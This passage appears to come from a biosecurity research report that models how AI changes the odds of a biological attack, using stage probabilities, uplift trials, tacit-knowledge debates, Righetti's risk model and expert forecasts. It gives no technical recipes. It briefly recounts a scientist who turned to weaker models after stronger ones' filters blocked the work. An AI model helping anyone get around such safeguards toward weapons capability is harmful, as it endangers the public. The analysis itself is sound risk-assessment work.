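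Once a company treats a threshold as crossed, it has less reason to keep measuring how far past it a model is. In an outside review of Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the company's assessment now concentrates on whether models can replace expert researchers or speed them up. Focusing on the question that remains open is sensible for Anthropic's own purposes, but it leaves a gap for a stage model of novices, because the best hands-on measurements come from 2025 and the later evidence is mostly about the AI systems themselves.

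The uplift an attacker gets also depends on the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and approved organisations can get Mythos. Most attackers would have access only to Fable, whose safeguards block much of the uplift the model could give. An assessor needs a separate uplift estimate for each version, along with a guess at how many attackers could get access to Mythos.

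### Help for people who are already trained

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, distinguished chatbots from biological design tools in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), arguing that design tools mainly increase the harm that the most capable people could do. In a stage model, a chatbot raises the probability of completing a stage for people who were unlikely to complete it. A design tool might leave every stage probability unchanged and still add to the risk by making a successful attack more damaging.

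AI agents are weakening the distinction. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can carry out the first steps of using such tools. That could reduce the expertise a person needs, although the first steps are some way from a finished design. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents can now run some design work on their own, and that experts can use them to try far more designs than before. Trying more designs raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

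Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. If AI speeds up desk work but making and testing designs remains as slow as before, that laboratory work becomes the binding constraint. The report concerns legitimate science, but the same probably applies to an attacker's laboratory.

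Laboratory automation could relax that constraint as well. According to GovAI, there are early examples of AI choosing experiments that people then carry out, and some companies are working on automating the physical work. In a stage model, automating that work would be a bigger change than better advice, because the user would no longer have to do it by hand. No published trial has measured how much automation would help someone without training, and an attacker would also need access to the equipment.

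No bench trial has compared trained people with and without AI either. The existing evidence is observational. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the five cases behind September's news reports, all involving working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and much of the research had plausible medical uses.

Claude helped mostly with desk work. In one case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks. The company judged that the models gave limited help, mainly clerical, with data analysis and with ideas for studies and their design. In another, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. In a third, Anthropic's filters blocked requests about a grant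 application, though Claude later gave editorial help with papers from the same research. The other two scientists used Claude in computational design projects. The filters mostly allowed this work because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons.

These people already had institutional support, so they probably didn't lack planning, acquisition or laboratory skill. Help with a grant application saves them time and may bring in money, but it doesn't change whether they can do the experiment. That is closer to the focus mechanism than to supplying a missing stage. The design projects are harder to classify, because Claude was contributing to the science itself.

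The cases are limited as measurements because they have no comparison group, so how much the scientists would have achieved without Claude is Anthropic's estimate. The company also chose them as notable examples, and it could see only what people typed. When it examined 30 days of use linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The filters also affected what it saw. The scientist with the weaker models used them because the stronger ones blocked the work, so that case is better evidence of how well the safeguards held than of what the best models could add. Anthropic has said elsewhere that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they "could not find anywhere else".

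### Acquisition and delivery

No published trial has measured whether AI makes people better at acquisition or delivery. The Active Site participants used a working laboratory and chose their materials from a list. Hong and colleagues state that they left out obtaining materials and setting up the premises, and that their results don't show whether participants could have established their own laboratory. Planning exercises cover these stages only by asking people to write about them. OpenAI's 2024 questions, for instance, ran from the first idea to the release, but a grader can judge whether an answer about delivery is accurate without learning whether the person who wrote it could carry it out.

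An analyst who has no measurement for a stage usually leaves its probability unchanged, which assumes that AI's ratio there is exactly 1. That may be roughly right where an actor is short of money or premises. But if AI improved an actor's chances by half at both acquisition and delivery, the overall ratio would be 2.25 times what the analyst reported, even if the analyst had measured the laboratory stage perfectly.

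Researchers could probably learn something about acquisition from a harmless substitute, such as asking volunteers to equip a small teaching laboratory on a fixed budget, with and without AI. Delivery is harder to study because a realistic exercise might teach participants something dangerous, and few past groups reached that stage, which leaves little to compare the results with. Estimates for delivery, including how much AI would help, will probably keep depending on expert judgement for some time.

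## Testing whether several constraints bind at once

Sceptics can accept every result from the laboratory trials and still doubt that AI adds much to the danger. They think an attacker is usually short of several things at once, so even if AI helps with one, the others will still stop the attack. Nobody has tested this directly, because no trial has followed anyone through all the stages. But an analyst can add the claim to the model and see how much the risk estimate depends on it.

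### What an attacker needs besides instructions

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the argument most fully in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that past programmes had less trouble acquiring technology than building tacit knowledge, combining the work of different specialists, and adapting written procedures to their own staff and facilities. An assessment of a single stage misses most of these difficulties.

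Tacit knowledge includes more than individual bench skill. Scientists may be unaware of some of the habits that make their experiments work, so a newcomer can learn these only by working beside them for a long time. Teams also develop what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls communal knowledge, which no member has in full and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. If so, the best-shot rule overestimates what a newly formed group can do, because specialists who haven't worked together lack this shared knowledge. An AI system that replaced a missing specialist wouldn't supply it either.

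The stages also have to fit together, because work that succeeded at one stage can be spoiled before the next is finished. A stage model doesn't need an extra stage for this, because each stage's probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages and should already include the chance that something goes wrong in between. But a trial that gives everyone a fresh start at each task doesn't measure that chance. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the work survives each of the three handovers 70% of the time. An analyst who measured the stages separately would overstate the chance of success almost threefold, since 0.7³ is 0.34. If AI didn't affect the handovers, the ratio of success with AI to success without it would still be right, but the gain in percentage points would be almost three times too large.

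Problems at one stage can also spread to others. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of a covert programme that gets round export controls by buying from several sources. Its purchases may then be incompatible, which leads to more experiments and more gaps in its knowledge. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's extracts from her book, includes a passage disputing that expertise from a civilian laboratory carries over easily to weapons work. A trained biologist may therefore have more gaps in knowledge than a degree suggests.

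In 2013, Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* made a similar complaint about American intelligence assessments. It contrasts two models of how biotechnology develops. In the "biotech revolution" model, technology improves along a predictable path and spreads to anyone who wants it, so the threat grows quickly. The "biotech evolution" model, which Vogel favours, comes from case studies, some of which followed a technology for 20 or 30 years. It describes slow, uneven progress that depends on institutions, money and local practice. Analysts who count publications, equipment and materials will nearly always find a rising threat, because all of these become more common, but the counts don't measure whether a particular group can make any of it work where it is.

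Vogel adds that a new biotechnology has typically taken 35 years to become useful. This figure is weak evidence about attackers because it comes from commercial products, which must be safe and reliable enough to sell.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applied the argument to language models, arguing that an attack may remain unlikely even if AI makes information much easier to get. It also concluded that the models posed no immediate risk, but that conclusion is now out of date because it drew on studies of systems from 2023 and 2024. The argument doesn't depend on those studies. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected the information people get from a language model with their success at later steps.

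They also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. That figure counts people who already lack very little, but it doesn't measure how many others lack one requirement and how many lack three.

Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, an essay from early 2024, doubts that AI could enable a group without expertise, equipment and the capacity to experiment, and adds that anyone who had all of these probably wouldn't need AI. It suggests that few people fall between these two groups, but its argument leaves out people who have some of these things. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, think that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields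 might use it to fill a gap in their knowledge. The sceptical argument therefore holds only if people like these are rare, or have other gaps that AI doesn't fill.

### Giving the ten a second weakness

The sceptical case differs from the earlier example of 1,000 would-be attackers in one number. The ten now have a 2% chance at laboratory work instead of 80%, while their chances remain 2% at the knowledge stage and 80% at operations. The other 990 keep their chances of 30%, 2% and 10%. AI still raises everyone to 60% at the knowledge stage.

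AI still makes each of the ten thirty times as likely to succeed. But their expected number of successes rises only from 0.003 to 0.096, whereas it reached 3.84 in the original example. The total for all 1,000 people rises about 2.2-fold instead of sevenfold, and the ten account for 14% of the increase, down from 86%.

The next table adds help with laboratory work.

| What AI improves | Expected successes, the ten | Expected successes, the 990 | All 1,000 | Ratio to no AI |
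|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.003 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Knowledge to 60% for everyone | 0.096 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 2.2 |
| The same, plus laboratory work to 80% for the ten | 3.84 | 1.19 | 5.03 | 8.4 |
| The same, plus laboratory work to 10% for everyone | 0.48 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 11 |
| The same, plus laboratory work to 80% for everyone | 3.84 | 47.5 | 51.4 | 86 |

Whether this model supports the sceptic or the worrier depends on whether AI helps the ten with one stage or two. Help with knowledge alone adds 0.09 expected successes, and help with laboratory work alone adds 0.12. Help with both adds 3.84, about eighteen times the sum of the separate gains. Two good studies that each tested one kind of help could therefore both correctly find little effect, and readers would be wrong to infer that the combination also has little effect.

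Nearly everyone in this population is bad at laboratory work, so if AI improves that stage for everyone, the danger no longer comes mainly from a few unusual people. The last two rows show this effect, which the original example couldn't. Raising everyone's chance from 2% to 10% produces more expected successes than raising only the ten to 80%. Nobody has shown that AI can do either. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models of mid-2025 multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. If AI did that for everyone's laboratory work, the total would be about three times what it is without AI.

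In the product model, a second weakness lowers someone's chance of success before AI help, but AI still multiplies that chance by the same ratio. The sceptical argument is therefore mostly about absolute numbers. A sceptic who claims that help with one stage makes no difference at all has to use the strict weakest-link model.

### Whether tacit knowledge is a real barrier

The original ten and the sceptic's ten differ only in their chance at laboratory work, so the dispute depends heavily on how hard that stage is for a determined person. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post on the paper, they break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities. They reason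 that an AI model might be able to put guidance on each capability into words, and that knowledge is no longer tacit once this has been done.

Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian far-right terrorist who had no scientific training but built a working bomb alone with the help of online sources, repeatedly solving problems that the instructions hadn't covered. The case also counts against the argument about integration, since one untrained person managed several different stages. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 and got what they judged to be accurate guidance for a demanding piece of laboratory work.

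The bomber's success shows that an untrained person can do this sort of work, but not how often one would succeed, because nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. The work was also chemistry, where Danzig thinks a recipe is more useful than it is in biology. Brent and McKelvey reply that the bomber's work was more complex than the relevant biology. But people may be able to learn a complex procedure from a text more easily than a simple one that depends on touch and judgement.

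The conversations with AI models have a different limitation, since they show that a model could give the guidance but don't show that a novice could follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes the middle position that general-purpose AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that the argument works only for a narrow kind of tacit knowledge, tips and techniques a scientist could write down if asked. Novices also can't tell when an AI system's instructions are wrong, and even perfect instructions wouldn't give them the skill to carry out the work or adapt it to their own laboratory.

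The recount by Rodriguez and colleagues supports the first part of that objection, since many novices in the Active Site trial did follow bad advice. It supports the second part less well. Of the participants who had made workable choices, 41% succeeded at the hands-on work, which is a lot for people with almost no experience if the skill takes years to learn. However, that figure comes from only one task in a well-equipped laboratory.

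Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article from SecureBio, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks without it, and that learning to follow a whole procedure reliably or recognise common failures takes weeks to months. They estimate that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they think some dangerous outcomes don't require it, and they warn against relying on inexperience for security. As evidence that basic skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American universities awarded in 2022, and the high-school students who enter an international engineering-biology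 competition.

Most of those people had teachers and working laboratories. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, and an attacker working in secret can't easily find a mentor. A recorded demonstration might replace some of that teaching. Hong and colleagues think this may be why the participants in their trial valued videos highly, and suggest that novices might get more from AI through augmented reality than through text.

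Jia and colleagues estimate that adjusting a procedure to different equipment or local conditions takes months to years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that this adaptation is slow, but only she thinks that an attacker can't avoid it. Whether an attacker can avoid it probably depends on the attacker's goal. A state that wants a reliable weapon in large quantities can't skip adaptation, but someone who would accept a poor result might skip part of it. An analyst should therefore settle how ambitious an attack is before deciding how many constraints apply.

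If laboratory skill is mainly a matter of time, the ten may lack persistence. Suppose that all ten would work for at least a month, that the number who persist halves each time the required effort doubles, as Righetti assumes, and that those who persist reach an 80% chance of succeeding at laboratory work. If learning takes two months, half of them persist, and with AI's help on the knowledge stage the ten could expect about 1.9 successes. If learning takes a year, about 8% persist, and the expected number with the same help is about 0.3. Both figures lie between the sceptic's 0.096 and the original example's 3.84.

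A low skill barrier also makes AI's help with information more important. If many people can learn the laboratory work, more of them will lack only knowledge, which is where studies have measured AI's largest effects. The difficulty of laboratory work is therefore the most important part of the sceptics' argument.

### How long the barriers will last

Even if several constraints bind today, some may not last. Anterola and colleagues think design tools and laboratory automation are already weakening the later barriers, and they call reassurance from the weakest link "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". In Righetti's terms, AI would be reducing several layers of defence at once. Anterola and colleagues also note that none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete attack. It shows separate capabilities, the sort of evidence Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people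 overrate.

When several barriers fall one after another, most of the added risk comes from the last one. Suppose an attacker needs four things and has an independent 10% chance of managing each. The chance of managing all four is 0.01%. If new technology raises these chances to 60% one at a time, the overall chance rises to 0.06%, then 0.36%, then 2.2%, then 13%. Each improvement multiplies the overall chance by six, but the first three together add only about 2 percentage points, while the last adds about 11. After three large improvements, an observer could say, accurately, that the attacker would still nearly always fail and that little of the danger described in earlier warnings had appeared.

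If several constraints bind at once, the record of failed predictions is harder to interpret. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a 2014 paper, quotes an earlier article that called synthetic biology a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Another 2014 paper, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, listed five "myths" behind the belief that the field was making biology accessible to anyone. The predictions could have failed because the barriers never fell, in which case the sceptics were right, or because the barriers were falling gradually and the last few were still in place. An analyst needs to know whether the chance of success at each stage has changed, because the absence of attacks is consistent with both explanations.

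The sceptics' evidence is mainly about the past. According to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, detailed information on bioweapon programmes is scarce, especially for terrorist groups, so academic case studies mostly explain why past programmes failed. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* recommends Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book but doubts its optimism that future biotechnology won't drastically erode the barriers.

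Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the move from a computer design to physical work a "significant pinch point", and quotes a 2025 report by the US National Academies which found that biological AI tools don't necessarily make it easier. But Sundaram also notes that biologists are trying hard to standardise and automate their work, for good reasons, and that AI-assisted training may soon involve much more than a list of instructions. How much any of this helps depends partly on an actor's "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in and use new knowledge, so an attacker with very little of it could have excellent tools and still fail.

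New tools can also add requirements. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants assessors to ask which stage a technology helps with, whether the effect extends beyond that stage, what complications it introduces and what expertise it requires. In the product model, a tool that doubles the chance of success at one stage leaves the overall chance unchanged if it is so hard to operate that it halves the chance at another. AI agents that operate specialised tools could remove that difficulty, so an assessor has to ask these questions again when such an agent appears.

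Anterola and colleagues account for the sceptical argument in the doubling threshold they sketch. It would apply at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, and only if the gains were concentrated at the bottleneck stages. They add the bottleneck condition because AI models already do so well on tests of biological information that further gains there might trigger the threshold without changing the chance of a successful attack. Nobody can apply the threshold yet, because the stage-by-stage estimates it requires don't exist.

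The condition could also miss the most worrying people in the original example, the ten who lacked only knowledge. AI made the population's expected successes seven times as high without improving any physical or tacit stage, and the proposed rule would count none of that increase. A very high test score shows that the AI model knows the answers, but it doesn't show that every attacker could have found them without it. Defining the bottleneck separately for each actor type would be safer.

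### Observations that would separate the two views

The clearest test would remove one barrier and see whether people then succeed. If they do no better, the result is ambiguous, because a second barrier may have stopped them. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by testing two kinds of help separately and together.

Suppose researchers recruit people for a harmless exercise with a knowledge stage and a laboratory stage. AI advice raises the chance of passing the first stage from 2% to 60%, and hands-on training raises the chance of passing the second to 80%, unless it was already 80%.

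| Help given | Success if people lack only knowledge | Success if they also lack laboratory skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.04% |
| AI advice | 48% | 1.2% |
| Hands-on training | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Both | 48% | 48% |

With 75 people in each group, AI advice alone would produce about 36 successes if knowledge were the only gap, and about one if there were a second gap. In the second case, researchers who left out the combined group would probably conclude that AI was useless. The combined group would show how much AI could help people who had learned the laboratory work some other way.

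The recount of the Active Site trial gives a rough version of this table for a single task. On the simple assumptions used earlier, either correct choices at the computer or perfect bench work alone would have roughly doubled the AI group's 16% success rate. Both together would have raised it to 78%, the share of the group that began the task. As the sceptics argue, more than one thing held people back in this task, but help with only one of them would still have raised the success rate considerably.

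It would also be useful to observe whether AI helps the same person at several stages. If AI raised the chance of success at each of five stages by 30%, overall success would be 3.7 times as likely, though the gain at each stage would look modest. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovering from failure. Recovery deserves more attention than it gets, because someone who can diagnose a failure and try again may eventually get past a constraint that would stop a person with only one attempt.

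Gains spread across several steps aren't enough if they miss the hardest one, as they did in the Active Site trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* can't settle the question either. It concludes that AI may be lowering the barriers of both expertise and tacit knowledge, but its participants did no bench work, so it has direct evidence only about the parts of expertise that people can use at a computer.

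Testing people with partial skills would give the most direct evidence of how common it is to lack only one capability. Researchers could recruit people with good bench skills but little knowledge, give half of them AI, and have everyone complete a linked sequence in which each step uses the product of the one before. If most of those with AI finished, it would be realistic to describe such people as having a single gap. If they did well at each step but rarely finished the sequence, integrating the steps would look like a separate constraint. Some participants could then repeat the work in an unfamiliar laboratory with different equipment, to show how much local adaptation matters and whether AI shortens it.

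The same exercise could test the claims about communal knowledge. Under the best-shot rule, a team of strangers should do as well at each step as its best member does alone. If new teams did clearly worse than that, and established teams with similar individual skills did not, the result would support the claim that a group needs more than a set of experts. Researchers could give AI to some of the new teams to see whether it closes the gap. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to turn information into practical ability more easily than lone actors, by pooling skills and equipment. If communal knowledge takes years to build, that advantage may be smaller than they expect, at least for newly formed groups.

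Studying ordinary laboratories could provide evidence sooner than a new trial. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes watching scientists who already use AI in their experiments and recording where they get stuck and how they recover. This would provide little evidence about novices or delivery, but it could show whether people who overcome one obstacle with AI's help usually finish the work or soon meet another obstacle.

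## Putting numbers into the model

Until researchers run such studies, analysts who need a figure have to combine existing measurements with judgement. Righetti's model is the most detailed public attempt. It covers lone attackers and very small groups trying to start an epidemic, and excludes larger organisations and states.

### Six factors and three types of attacker

The model multiplies six quantities:

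expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people of a given type who could afford to try. L is the share of them who could do the lab work if they had a working laboratory and nobody tried to stop them. O is the share of those who would also manage all the practical tasks outside the laboratory. R is the yearly rate of attempts, where an attempt means at least a month's effort. E is the chance that a completed attack kills at least 10,000 people, and D is the average number of deaths if it does. Only L and O are stage probabilities, while A and R describe the population and E and D describe the consequences.

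| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Degree and wealth statistics |
| L: laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Expert judgement |
| O: operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% | Other kinds of plot and crime |
| R: attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | A few past cases, other violence |
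| E: chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Mostly private expert discussions |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

The number of people is among the best-supported figures. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. The working-age population spans about 45 graduating years, but earlier years produced fewer doctorates and taught older methods, so Righetti counts the 45 as equivalent to 16 recent years. If 60% of these people could afford to try, and the world has 3.5 times as many such people as the United States, the total is about 87,000. Righetti rounds this to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after checking it against private estimates.

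Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. The people Righetti consulted included Brent and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who disagree about tacit knowledge. Some interviewees thought that even biologists with doctorates would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. In an earlier assessment by Rose and colleagues, 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of success and novices 0% to 5%. A larger survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates, and error rates from other technical work suggested 13% and 0.02%. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%.

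Righetti uses other crimes to estimate the chance of operational success. Of 32 known plots against American presidents since the Second World War, two injured their target. Righetti treats that 6% as a lower bound because presidents are so well guarded. Of 23 elaborate heists, 18 succeeded, and that 78% is the upper bound because the thieves had more resources and the sample probably favours successes. Another estimate assumes four difficult steps with a 30% failure rate each, which gives 0.7⁴, or 24%. The database of non-state weapons attempts described earlier suggests about 20%. Most interviewees considered this stage much easier than the laboratory work.

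The attempt rate is the input that depends most on guesswork. Righetti finds about two comparable cases among science graduates in 30 years, or roughly 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, but many attempts may never become public. For one well-known poison, the United States has a public incident about once every three years, yet some experts believe more than ten people a year intend to use it. Nearly all interviewees agreed that people who want to cause an epidemic are exceptionally rare, though several thought an attempt once in a generation was plausible.

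Righetti says little about how the 20% for E was estimated, because the details are sensitive. D is based on more data, but its average depends on a few enormous epidemics. Excluding epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowers most published averages from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million.

### From eleven times the people to seven times the risk

In the main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work, and an expert panel rates their AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Righetti then raises laboratory success to 11% for graduates, 40% for PhDs and 1% for everyone else, and doubles the attempt rate for the last group and for graduates. The simulations give these results:

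| Result | Without the AI advance | With it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People capable of both stages | 89,000 | 981,000 | 11 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 7 |

Operational success stays the same, although the scenario includes help with operations, because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. AI makes operations easier, but it also gets less capable people through the laboratory stage, and they would otherwise do worse at operations.

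Multiplying the central values by hand shows why the risk rises less than the number of capable people.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, without AI | 19,500 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 123,500 |
| Capable people, with AI | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,131,000 |
| Completed attacks per 1,000 years, without AI | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
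| Completed attacks per 1,000 years, with AI | 11.7 | 34.3 | 10.4 | 56.4 |
| Growth in attacks | 2 times | 22 times | 20 times | 7 times |

Without AI, PhDs are 16% of the capable people but account for 74% of the attacks, because they are much more likely to try. AI doubles the risk from PhDs. The risk from graduates and everyone else starts at a quarter of the total but rises about twentyfold. With AI, graduates account for 61% of the total risk.

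The sevenfold increase also depends on more people trying. If the attempt rates stayed the same, the hand calculation would give 0.68% a year, about four times the starting risk, instead of 1.13%. No laboratory trial could measure the part of the increase that comes from additional attempts.

Righetti shows the same interaction by changing the figures for graduates alone. Raising their laboratory success to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths above 100,000. The first change multiplies the graduates' contribution by ten and the second by about 33, so together they multiply it by about 333, while the other groups' contributions stay fixed. One attempt per million is an extreme assumption, though, because it is more than three times the top of Righetti's range for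 graduates.

### Two traps in the printed figures

The summary table labels the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. An analyst who trusted the label would give PhDs about a 33% chance of succeeding at operations and the other groups about 70%. This would more than double the estimated number of capable people and make experts look worse at operations than novices. The report's figure for graduates also varies, from 26% in one table to 33% in the summary and 50% after an upward adjustment mentioned in the text.

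Multiplying the printed central values also doesn't exactly reproduce the simulated results. Multiplication gives 123,500 capable people, while the simulations give 89,000. The chance of an epidemic is close, at 0.16% by multiplication and 0.15% in the simulations, but 0.15% of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 a year, almost twice the reported 2,000. The simulations draw each factor from a wide, skewed range, and the reported results are medians. The range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. The geometric mean of those endpoints is 1 million, well below the average of 2.5 million.

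This matters for deciding how much to spend on safeguards, because an expected loss should be an average over all the possibilities, including the unlikely terrible ones. Here the average is higher than the median. If the simulated values follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for lopsided quantities, their averages are about four times their medians. Expected deaths would then rise from about 8,000 to 58,000 a year. Righetti values the increase of 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, and using averages would raise that to roughly $400 billion.

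### Where better evidence would help most

Righetti gives 90% ranges for every factor. For PhDs, the number of people and their laboratory success each span a factor of 10, operational success a factor of 2.5, and the attempt rate a factor of 100. Together these give a yearly chance of between 0.02% and 6% that a PhD carries out an attack, a 300-fold range.

If the errors are independent and the ranges roughly lognormal, a perfect laboratory trial of PhDs would narrow the 300-fold range only to about 190-fold, whereas knowing the attempt rate exactly would narrow it to about 30-fold. Nobody can measure the attempt rate in a trial, but Righetti thinks government agencies may have private information that would help estimate it. Laboratory trials are still worth running because they measure what AI changes, and the proportional change can be fairly certain even when the starting risk isn't.

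The Active Site trial appeared after Righetti's report, and its results can now go into the model. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical laboratory task 1.42 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). If that ratio applied to the whole laboratory stage for graduates and everyone else, and nothing else changed, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.18% (range 0.15% to 0.23%). This is a rough estimate for the AI models of mid-2025, and it may be too high, because participants with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete all three core tasks.

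### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed a draft of the model in spring 2025 and supplied their own figures. The experts included Vogel, whose sceptical account of biotechnology was discussed earlier. Righetti had sought out people with differing views, advised them to spend about five hours on the task, and let them give final answers that differed from the model's output.

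Their median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without the AI advance to 0.6% with it, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The six experts' estimate alone rose threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while Righetti's rose sevenfold. The experts also expected the number of capable people to reach only 350,000.

The reviewers disagreed more than these medians suggest. For some factors, one reviewer's 90% range lay entirely above another's, so each considered the other's whole range unlikely. Four reviewers thought technical training made people less likely to turn to terrorism, while two thought the opposite. Several doubted that operational success was a useful factor, and one could not separate it from laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined". Three declined to raise the attempt rate in the AI scenario, which removes much of the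 increase.

The reviewers' agreement with Righetti on the medians only modestly supports the model. They had all read Righetti's figures and reasoning before giving their own, which probably drew their answers closer to Righetti's.

### Forecasts from people who had not seen the model

Bridget Williams and colleagues ran a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who didn't see Righetti's estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete the laboratory work.

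The survey's estimate covers accidents as well as attacks, which may explain part of its higher starting figure. It also uses a higher death threshold than Righetti's model. In Righetti's model, raising graduates' laboratory success to 50% alone would increase the yearly risk from 0.16% to about 1.7%. This multiplies the risk by about 11, compared with about 4 in the survey. The increases are closer in percentage points, at 1.5 in the model and 0.95 in the survey.

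Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters that year in connection with the Active Site trial, their median estimate was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels were different and the questions differed slightly, but it suggests that people give a test score more weight while it is hypothetical than after an AI model has achieved it.

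Of those 77 forecasters, 65 answered again once they knew the trial's results. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and that the median fell to 0.2%. A quarter of their first answers had been at or below 0.005%, and another quarter at or above 1%. Their second answers were much closer together, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates.

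| Source | Event | Yearly risk at the start | Risk under a stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attack killing at least 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% with AI help in the laboratory and with operations |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% in the same scenario |
| 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.25% if half of non-experts could do the laboratory work |
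| 77 forecasters | Human-caused outbreak killing at least 100,000 or costing $1 trillion | 0.3% | 0.7% if a repeat trial found a fivefold uplift |

The last row fits Righetti's model surprisingly well. If graduates and everyone else became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and nothing else changed, the risk in the hand calculation would double, from 0.16% to 0.33%. The forecasters may have reasoned similarly, treating experts and accidents as a part of the risk that help for novices doesn't affect.

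### Rival models

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) also multiplies step probabilities by expected casualties, but gets the probabilities from an AI model's written instructions. A program compares each step with the 20 most similar examples and predicts whether it would work, so the score can be updated quickly for every new AI model. However, the score measures the quality of the text, and the Active Site trial showed that a novice's results can fall far short of an AI model's test scores.

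The same method sets the number of attempts at 30, the count of mass murders in 2017. Righetti's attempt rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, two of them by people with neither kind of degree, who almost never succeed. With everything else equal, using 30 instead of 2.6 would make the estimated harm more than eleven times as large. Anterola and colleagues avoid the problem by giving no values for attack frequency or harm, so their model can't yet produce an estimate of yearly risk.

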